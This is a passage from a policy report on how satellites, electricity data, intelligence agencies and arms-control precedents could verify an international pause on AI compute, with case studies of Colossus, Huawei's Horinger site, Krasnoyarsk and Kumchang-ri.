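The public estimate for Colossus 1 has since improved because the companies disclosed more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts IT power at 340 MW, based partly on Elon Musk's posts about the number of chips. In May 2026 Anthropic, which rents all of Colossus 1, said the site had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI had counted 230,000 GPUs from earlier reports.

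In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, images make it hard to determine how many chips a building holds, what type they are, or how much power they use. The Federation replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction independently and make rough estimates of capacity.

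The study accepts most of the objection, agreeing that no camera above a roof can see GPUs and that the capacity estimates are approximate. Epoch AI's work since 2024 has answered Heim and Pilz best on power, where counting cooling units gives a usable range. For the number and type of chips, Epoch AI still depends on company statements and sales estimates. The study is also not an independent test of Epoch AI's method, because its author had worked on the database.

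According to the study, analysts probably could not find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may be too generic. Epoch AI's success in Mississippi is consistent with this, since its researchers started with a newspaper report and a county. Recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so a public group cannot simply photograph a whole country every month.

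### How much of the world's computing power has an address

When Epoch AI started the database in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated their computing power at 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about 15 percent of the world's stock at the time. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15 percent figure to a later, larger stock, but these sites would make up only about 12 percent of it.

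Coverage has roughly tripled since then, even though the world's stock of AI chips has grown quickly. The latest version of Epoch AI's database lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 160 megawatts each. The 46 percent coverage estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, because Epoch AI divides one uncertain number, the computing power at the sites in its database, by another, the computing power that chipmakers have sold.

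Much of the gap exists because Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that the many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The missing 54 percent therefore combines older data centers and small clusters with any that someone has deliberately hidden, and the total can't be used to tell them apart. Judging by the past year, more staff would quickly close some of the gap, but even a very large hidden cluster could go unnoticed in a gap of this size.

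### Why small sites disappear

The best public test of how detection depends on size used an image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. 10 MW can power roughly 10,000 chips like the H100.

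Four misses are too few to set a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis. A better classifier might find smaller sites. The test also does not establish Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that satellites "reliably" detect sites above 10 MW, because Clymer could only test the classifier on data centers that someone had already found. A perfect score on those would not show how often the classifier raises false alarms. If a classifier scanned a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one percent, it would produce 10,000 false leads. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were only between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, though they thought this was probably an undercount.

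Even so, there are good physical reasons to expect detection to fail at around this size. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it produces about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. Clusters with fewer chips have more ordinary cooling equipment, which makes them harder to detect.

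| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | What else has this equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The smallest of these clusters would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but they too can photograph only the outside, and a hostile government can keep them out of its airspace.

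Electricity records have a similar problem. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centers use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. A utility would see a 10 MW load but couldn't tell from the load alone that AI was the cause, and a 0.1 MW load would be one among millions of ordinary customers. Utility records are also rarely public, so residents and researchers would need the utility's help to see them.

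Large sites do not always stand out either. Epoch AI says that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A building with that many chips probably draws more than 10 MW. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips get hotter, and its researchers could still recognise Amazon's buildings by comparing them with others. A government that wanted to hide a cluster would presumably avoid a familiar design.

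Chips are also improving, so a site can gain computing power without getting bigger. At Abilene, 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,400 H100-equivalents, going by Epoch AI's figures for the whole site. At Colossus 1, which has older chips, the same amount of power supports about 8,100. Epoch AI's projection for the last planned building at Google's Omaha site, due in 2028, implies about 51,000 per 10 MW. That projection could easily be wrong, but if it's close, a barely detectable building would have five times as much computing power as Koopmanschap and Barten assumed.

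How much this matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Breaking a 10^27 FLOP ban within a year would take the equivalent of 65,000 H100s. A site with that much computing power would use more than 50 MW with the chips at Abilene, which is well within the range where public monitors do best, but only about 13 MW with the chips that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028. A thousand H100s could break a 10^24 FLOP ban in weeks while drawing about 1 MW, and the equipment outside the building might look like a supermarket's. Satellite images could therefore support a permissive agreement, at least for a few years, but they would be nearly useless for finding violations of the strictest one.

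All this assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They regard concealment as one of the least investigated parts of the problem.

Colossus 1 suggests that converting a factory could make a GPU cluster harder to spot. xAI put the data center in a former Electrolux factory. By Epoch AI's timeline, construction began in late April 2024, and 100,000 H100-equivalents were running by early September. At Abilene, where the builders started with bare land, about 16 months passed between the first clearing and the first working building. Free images show land clearing best, and converting a factory can avoid that stage. The cooling units and substations would still be visible at that scale, but monitors would have about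 four months to notice them, and a factory may already have a large power supply and heavy equipment on its roof.

### What researchers learned about Huawei's Horinger data center

China is the hardest important test for public monitoring because foreign researchers cannot count on finding detailed permits there. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used the organization's cooling method to study one of the country's largest AI data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

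The site has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated their combined IT power at 286 MW.

Satellite images also showed which buildings were running. One showed water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured copies of the fan blades, which meant the fans were turning, because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these signs and the cars parked outside to date the first building's opening to June 2025, the second's to May 2026 and the third's to August. A local government notice suggested that the fourth would open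 by December.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the three working buildings contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That was about 7 percent of the computing power at the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They also searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Their search is strong evidence that Huawei has not built an enormous data center in the usual places, but weaker evidence about the rest of the country, because someone hiding a cluster could avoid the hubs.

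The number of chips is much less certain than the number of buildings. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei would need almost two years to break a ban at 10^27 FLOP with 36,000, and less than six months with 141,000. So even after buying several high-resolution images and studying the site in detail, public researchers could not tell whether it could break the most permissive proposed ban within a year.

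Cottier and Bye also had to assume what was inside. They inferred the chip types from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation. They find their result plausible because Horinger would have received about 11 percent of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, but that sales total comes from the same estimates. Epoch AI also assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. If Huawei filled the rest with similar chips, the total would rise to about 107,000 H100-equivalents without any new construction visible to satellites.

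Horinger was also not a secret. Work began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and Huawei's own documents describe servers there designed for training and running large models. The case shows that foreigners can roughly measure a large, acknowledged site in China after a delay and without permission, but not that they could find one the Chinese government wanted to hide.

### What images cannot show

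Heat can show that a data center is running and how hard its equipment is working, but not what its chips are computing. A cluster training a forbidden model gives off much the same heat as one answering customers' questions. Drones can confirm that cooling fans are spinning, as they did for a building in Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)*, and thermal satellites may soon detect activity more cheaply and across borders. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution heat image showing activity at a large data center in Rockdale, Texas. The site belonged to a bitcoin mining company, and a bitcoin mine can be as hot as an AI cluster.

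Images also don't show who is using the chips. AI companies rent much of their computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says that the arrangements for individual data centers are often secret. Developers may apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. They usually do this for commercial reasons, such as keeping land prices down, but a violator could use the same methods. The building would still be visible, but outsiders might not know which AI company was training models there.

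Public monitors depend on images that governments can restrict. American companies need a federal licence to operate imaging satellites, and the government can limit what they collect or sell on national security grounds. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through a US government programme. These included images from Maxar, now called Vantor, which supplies some of the images Epoch AI uses. Access returned within about a week, after Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal. The suspension applied only to the Ukrainian government's accounts, so researchers elsewhere could still buy images, but it showed how quickly the United States could cut off a supply that others relied on.

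A similar restriction during a dispute over a compute pause would hurt public monitors when their evidence mattered most. They would have some alternatives, because Airbus is European and an American order would not automatically bind it, and Sentinel-2 images are free. With only Sentinel-2, researchers could still watch for cleared land and new roofs, but could no longer count the fans or see whether they were turning.

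## What can intelligence agencies see that the public cannot?

Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, so a commercial operator cannot cut off their access to images. They can also intercept messages, recruit informants and, in their own country, demand records by law. How well these methods would work against a hidden GPU cluster is largely unknown, because no agency has published results from looking for one.

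*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates satellites, heat imaging, human sources and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. The ratings mean that governments could start using these methods soon, but a highly rated method could still miss many hidden sites.

### Classified images and heat

In a compute pause, spy satellites would mainly help to find hidden data centers and fabs. Their abilities are secret, but in August 2019 President Trump tweeted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad that independent analysts traced to an American spy satellite. They estimated that it showed details about 10 centimetres across, compared with about 30 centimetres in the commercial images that Epoch AI buys. A sharper picture would make it easier to identify cooling equipment, but a small cluster's chillers would still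 look like a supermarket's.

Coverage may matter more than image sharpness. Public researchers buy single images, but an agency can photograph the same region repeatedly. If an informant later names a building, the agency's analysts can check pictures taken before the roof went on. The public does not know how often American satellites photograph China's industrial areas, or whether anyone searches those pictures for data centers.

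Heat sensors could help to find covert data centers and to confirm that declared ones are still switched off. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay in a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly, and this might distinguish a covert site from other buildings. Confirming a shutdown should be easier, because verifiers would know where to look. Little public evidence supports either use. Agencies also have sensors for detecting underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these may not distinguish a data center from another underground project.

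*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites. It also cautions that well-hidden data centers would be hard to find if their operators are good at keeping secrets.

### Intercepted communications

Intercepted messages could help with every part of verification. They might reveal where a shipment of chips went, whether a fab had falsified its production records, or what a declared data center was really computing.

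The best public evidence of what interception can achieve involves Huawei, now China's leading maker of AI chips. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. According to *Der Spiegel*, the agency copied internal documents and a list of more than 1,400 customers. A current list would be extremely useful for chip accounting. But Huawei has had more than a decade to improve its security, and breaking into a company's ordinary office network is much easier than breaking into a secret project that a government has tried to isolate.

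If a violator splits a training run between several sites, the sites have to exchange data, which investigators can also look for. Scher and Thiergart think that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had them, and that 20 such clusters might together do the work of one with 100,000. However, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods would make the whole network "highly unlikely" to stay secret, partly because inspecting one site could lead to the others.

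Both could be right. If investigators had only a 5 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances were independent, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. The 5 percent figure is only an illustration. MIRI's argument also relies partly on challenge inspections, so an agency working without an agreement would have a harder job.

### Informants

Informants can tell an intelligence agency what a building is for, which photographs cannot show. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip production. A covert project would need some of these people, any of whom might reveal it. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed include human intelligence or interviews, and two also include monitoring where AI researchers work. Human intelligence is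 less effective against smaller sites because they employ fewer people who could reveal them.

American agencies have had serious trouble keeping informants in China. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. The CIA is still trying to recruit there, and in May 2025 it published two videos in Mandarin aimed at Chinese officials. The public doesn't know whether the CIA has a source near China's AI chips, and the agency would be very unlikely to reveal a good one.

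*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will flood the world with disinformation and noise, even as it makes technical collection cheap and accessible. AI may also help counterintelligence services predict where a CIA officer will meet a source, so human sources could become harder to run just as they become more valuable. These predictions have no record of results behind them yet.

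### Money, customs records and hidden trackers

Computing power is expensive enough to leave financial records. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, a cluster of 10,000 would cost over $300 million, not including the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for purchases of chips, raw materials and other data center components. Suppliers of the other specialised equipment that data centers need could also help.

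*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes adapting the checks that banks use against money laundering to find undeclared data centers. The idea is untested, and it seems more promising against a private company than against a state, which can pay domestic suppliers through its own banks without making any payment that a foreign government could see.

Governments can also see individual customs declarations, while the public usually sees only totals. The declarations might show which companies were responsible for the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records of server shipments, at least where smugglers filed paperwork.

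US officials have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought were at high risk of illegal diversion to China, Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge. They used the trackers only on shipments that were already under investigation, including some with servers made by Dell and Super Micro. In one case from 2024, officials put large trackers on the shipping boxes and hid smaller ones in the packaging or the servers themselves.

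Placing trackers in chip shipments is the clearest public example of a government doing something that researchers cannot. Unlike a sales record, a tracker can reveal the address where the chips arrived. But officials have to suspect a shipment and get access to it before it leaves, so the method could not help with chips that China makes and uses at home. Reuters did not report how many diverted chips the trackers had located, and some smugglers already knew to look for trackers.

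### Legal powers at home

A government has by far the most power to search its own territory. It can demand sales records from chipmakers, question employees, and inspect buildings. It can also obtain electricity data that outside researchers rarely see. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculated how much such data could reveal in the United States, and the results are encouraging.

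Parshall started with sixteen H100s, the smallest cluster that would need monitoring under the draft by Scher and colleagues. With cooling, the cluster would draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American households, so it would be very conspicuous in a home. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the US use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

Parshall then looked for the steady electricity use typical of an AI cluster. He measured it by load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, and a perfectly steady load has a load factor of 1. Among buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, he counted those with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a sample of real meters, only 6 of 796 buildings qualified. If that share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings of this size, inspectors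 would have about 3,700 to visit. The estimate from a national computer model of the building stock is only about eight. The sample was not representative and the model may miss unusual buildings, but even 3,700 visits looks manageable.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat a 100-kilowatt load as one among millions of commercial customers, which is fair if an investigator sees only the size of the load. Parshall shows that the way the load varies over the day narrows the search enormously, as long as nobody has tried to disguise it.

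Utilities have found loads this small before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility BC Hydro compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the amounts on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as sixteen H100s. This is better evidence than anything public about spy satellites, but the growers were stealing their electricity, and an AI developer who paid the bill would leave no gap between supply and metered use. Investigators would have to look for steady consumption instead. Sacramento's utility similarly used consumption data, though it looked for unusually high use, when it gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts.

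Electricity meter readings cannot conclusively identify disguised sites, so inspectors would have to visit buildings. Parshall finds that in many scenarios this would take around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes now. His analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power and most of the legal questions, though he notes that American law protects businesses from searches less strongly than homes and that officials could use administrative warrants.

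These powers would help a government catch a company that broke the rules without its knowledge, but they would do little to show a rival that the government itself was complying. The United States cannot order a Chinese utility to hand over its records, and China would have little reason to trust an American report that every site with suspicious electricity use had turned out to be a cold-storage warehouse. Each country would have to get the other's data by agreement or by spying.

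### How hard are agencies looking?

There is some public evidence that intelligence agencies are interested in foreign AI chips, but almost none of how much effort they put into finding them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip export controls around the world. It also asked agencies to prioritise intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects with implications for national security. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had publicly estimated Huawei's production. That estimate and the shipment trackers show that officials were already working on parts of the problem.

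The same plan also gave them more to watch. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that it shifted American policy from mainly restricting AI exports towards promoting them, so more chips would go abroad. The United States publishes its total national intelligence budget but not how much goes to particular subjects, so people outside the government cannot tell how many analysts are looking for Chinese GPU clusters. Export enforcement is also narrower than verifying a pause. It targets chips that crossed a border illegally, while a pause would also cover legal purchases and Chinese-made chips.

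### How many chips could a country hide?

The most specific public estimate comes from *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario, Plan A, describes what the group would like governments to do. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centers that both can audit.

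Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and verifiers would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The group's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This assumes that the United States carries out the policies competently and that China starts an equally competent effort to divert chips one year before the agreement. The range is an 80 percent interval, so the model leaves a 20 percent chance that the true figure lies outside it. Alexander's 98.5 percent leaves a remainder of 1.5 percent, which is close to the pessimistic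 end of the range, but a larger diversion would still be possible.

The range sounds small because it is a share of the world's chips rather than of China's. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or perhaps 9 percent with smuggled chips. If China hid 1.4 percent of the world's total, it would be hiding between a sixth and a quarter of its own. The range therefore doesn't support Alexander's claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips under audit. China's share could be different by the time of an agreement, but it would have to be close to 100 percent for his claim to be right.

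Customer records would also have to be very complete for the estimate to hold. By Epoch AI's central estimate, chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 percent of the world's stock. Even if verifiers found every other chip in the world, they would have to find more than half of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5 percent. China might declare many of them voluntarily, since a chip smuggled past American officials is not necessarily hidden from Chinese ones. But for these chips, the sales records that Alexander mentions would often lead to the wrong buyer.

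The amounts are large in absolute terms. A member of the AI Futures team put the world's stock in the scenario at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000. Running at half speed, 500,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in under seven weeks.

The team accepts this because its plan does not require finding every chip. The legal projects would have hundreds of times as much computing power as a covert project, and Alexander reports that the team calculated it would take a covert project more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader asked why it would take that long to cover what had been about a year's progress before the pause, especially if the plan made new research public. A team member replied that computing power drives much of the progress,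 and that the plan relied on adding chips partly to limit the spread of better algorithms. The team also expects better verification technology to rule out a covert project by 2040. The team member was less sure about detection without that technology, but still thought other countries would very likely detect a project of that size.

One reader thought espionage had an over 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project, and argued that two governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement would be unlikely to cheat. The reader added that most GPUs might fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that could not replace them. Another replied that each country would still gain power by building AI slightly beyond the agreed limit, however low the limit was. A stricter pause would also need better detection because, as a team member pointed out, 100,000 hidden GPUs would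 give their owner little advantage under Plan A, but might give a real one if everyone else had dismantled their chips.

None of these figures comes from a test. The AI Futures Project calls its model a best guess, says that many on the team had different intuitions, and lists covert projects among the subjects that most need more research. Its interval helps show what the plan depends on, but it is not a measurement of what American intelligence can find.

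### What would it mean to find nothing?

Suppose that agencies search for a year and find no covert site. There may be none, or they may have missed it. How reassuring the result is depends on how likely a site seemed beforehand and how likely the search was to find it:

P(site, given that nobody found one) = P(site) × P(missed) ÷ [P(site) × P(missed) + P(no site)]

Suppose that before a search there is a 20 percent chance that a covert site exists, and that three methods each detect half of such sites and never raise a false alarm. If the methods work independently, all three will miss a site one time in eight. If none of them finds anything, the probability that a site exists falls to 0.2 × 0.125 ÷ (0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8), or about 3 percent.

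If the three methods always miss the same sites, the second and third add nothing, and the chance of missing a site is still one half. The probability that a site exists falls only to 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. The table gives both results for weaker methods and a higher starting probability. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Chance that each method finds a site | 20% before, independent | 20% before, fail together | 50% before, independent | 50% before, fail together |
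|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 11% | 11% | 33% |
| 20% | 11% | 17% | 34% | 44% |
| 10% | 15% | 18% | 42% | 47% |

Proposals for verification rely heavily on combining independent methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares a good system to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because one method can catch what another misses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that many AI agreements could be verified with little or no new technology, even under pessimistic assumptions.

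Against a capable government, though, the agencies' methods may all miss the same project. A state that is good at hiding a project from informants is probably also careful about its communications. The methods also depend on each other, because analysts often study a particular building only after an intercepted message or an informant has pointed them to it. If no lead comes, a satellite may photograph the building every week without anyone examining the images closely. For the same reason, repeating the same search the next year would add little.

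A failed search is also weaker evidence against a small site than against a large one. The deliberately hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out range from 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Three methods might each have a 50 percent chance of finding a site of 100,000 but only a 10 percent chance of finding one of 10,000. Even if the methods were independent, a search that found nothing would lower an initial probability of 20 percent to 3 percent for the larger site and 15 percent for the smaller one.

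Running at half speed, those 10,000 chips would need over six years to break a ban at 10^27 FLOP, but less than three days to break one at 10^24 FLOP. An agency that found nothing could therefore give real reassurance that the first ban was being followed, but very little about the second.

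## What does arms control show about public and secret verification?

Nobody has published the results of a search for a hidden GPU cluster, but governments and outsiders have searched for banned weapons for more than fifty years. In several cases the truth later came out, so the early claims can be checked against it.

### The 1972 agreements

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on nuclear arms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Neither provided for inspectors. Each country would check the other with its national technical means, which in practice meant mostly satellites.

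The ABM Treaty, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, and the Interim Agreement, as reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), contain the same three rules. Each side would use its technical means of verification in keeping with international law, would not interfere with the other's, and would not deliberately conceal anything in a way that impeded them. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices. That exception would matter a great deal in a compute pause, because data centers ordinarily house AI chips under a roof, and an owner could hide 10,000 of them without departing from normal practice.

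The agreements did not define national technical means. According to Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, the vagueness was intentional and gave both sides flexibility. It also suited their secrecy. The US government did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from space until 1978. The two governments took suspected violations to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. Its job included resolving ambiguous situations, according to NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear security.

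Outsiders had almost no means of checking compliance themselves. The first civilian Landsat satellite, launched in 1972, took pictures with 80-metre pixels, far too coarse to show a missile silo. Commercial images did not reach one-metre resolution until 1999, according to *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021).

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country might help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

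In July 1983 American analysts spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. In a secret report, the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), they estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier, based on similar radars whose construction they had followed. That is a long delay for a site where one building was going to be 86 metres high. It did little harm because the radar was still years from completion, but a data center could be finished in that time. xAI turned a factory into one with 100,000 H100-equivalents in about four months.

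The radar's location and direction were enough to show a violation, and even many experts who opposed the Reagan administration's arms control policies agreed that it broke the treaty. Its purpose was much less clear. The photo analysts thought it was for early warning, partly because its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other early-warning radars, while the antennas that managed missile defences around Moscow leaned at 25 degrees. The Defense Department emphasised that the radar could become part of a nationwide missile defence. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that intelligence analysts disagreed about how suitable it was for that.

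The public got its own evidence in April 1987, when *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a commercial satellite photo from a Swedish company. The picture appeared to confirm the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). By then the US government had known about the radar for almost four years.

That September the Soviet Union let three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two scientists visit the site, where they spent four hours and took about 1,000 photographs. *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that they found shoddy construction with no protection against a nuclear blast, and thought the radar unlikely ever to serve a missile defence. They concluded that it did not violate the treaty "at this time", because it was unfinished and so not yet "deployed". The State Department rejected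 this and suggested that the visit might be a propaganda ploy.

The visitors were probably right about the radar's purpose but wrong about the violation. A Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, had already conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that the antenna faced the interior of the country, contrary to the treaty. George Washington University has published the note. The visitors learned nothing new about the antenna's direction from four hours inside the buildings, and a satellite picture was better evidence of it.

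In July 1988, five years after the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar, President Reagan's advisers still disagreed about whether to declare it a "material breach", according to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989. He implied that the Soviet military had misled the country's civilian leaders about the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts, says the defence ministry chose the inland site because it was cheaper than a permitted one in the far north, which would have been extremely cold and had no infrastructure. The ministry said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

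Secret monitoring succeeded at Krasnoyarsk, where American intelligence found a real violation and correctly identified the rule it broke. But the argument that followed lasted six years. A compute pause could have the same problem if a ministry or company hid a cluster from its own government, which would then deny the violation in good faith.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its known plutonium facilities at Yongbyon, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the freeze. American agencies then started looking for secret facilities elsewhere. A 2019 article in the CIA's journal calls this a fundamentally different and more difficult task than watching a known site.

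In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a copy of the Yongbyon plutonium facilities. Other agencies were less sure. In August *The New York Times* reported the suspicion, citing unnamed officials. The Pentagon said the story was inaccurate, but the press largely ignored the denial, according to the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea’s Underground Construction*. By October a South Korean opposition politician was claiming that North Korea would soon be able to make eight to ten nuclear weapons a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni*.

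After months of negotiation, North Korea admitted a team of 14 Americans in May 1999, in return for what the CIA article says was 400,000 tons of food aid. According to the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team spent two days underground, measuring and filming every tunnel. Most were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The department concluded that the site did not violate the agreement and was badly suited to a plutonium reactor, although North Korea could have adapted it with substantial changes.

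Satellites had correctly shown a big excavation, but the analysts had guessed what it was for. The CIA article attributes the wrong guess to their firm belief that North Korea was cheating somewhere. In 1994 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons program whatever agreements it signed.

He had a point, because North Korea was cheating elsewhere. By 2002 American intelligence had evidence that it was buying large quantities of equipment for enriching uranium, an alternative route to a bomb, and in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors an enrichment plant. A government that was sure a rival was hiding a cluster of chips might likewise mistake a large underground building for the cluster, and finding the building empty would not prove that the rival was honest.

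Before the visit, outsiders could do little more than point out that the evidence for the claim was thin, and only someone who went inside could settle the matter.

### The seismic stations of 1986

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the size, or yield, of Soviet tests from seismic waves that reached stations abroad, using a formula of this kind:

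Magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The constant *a* depends on the rock under the test site. The rock at the American site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. If *b* is 0.75, a typical value, and an analyst's value for *a* is too low by 0.2, a legal test of 100 kilotons will look like an illegal one of 185 kilotons.

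The Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that the accusation was wrong because the estimates did not properly account for the difference in geology. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

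Meanwhile, scientists had begun collecting data inside the Soviet Union. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986, and by August American and Soviet scientists were jointly running three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The Soviet Union had paused its nuclear testing, so the stations first recorded earthquakes and ordinary explosions. One station detected a chemical explosion of only 10 tons from 255 kilometres away.

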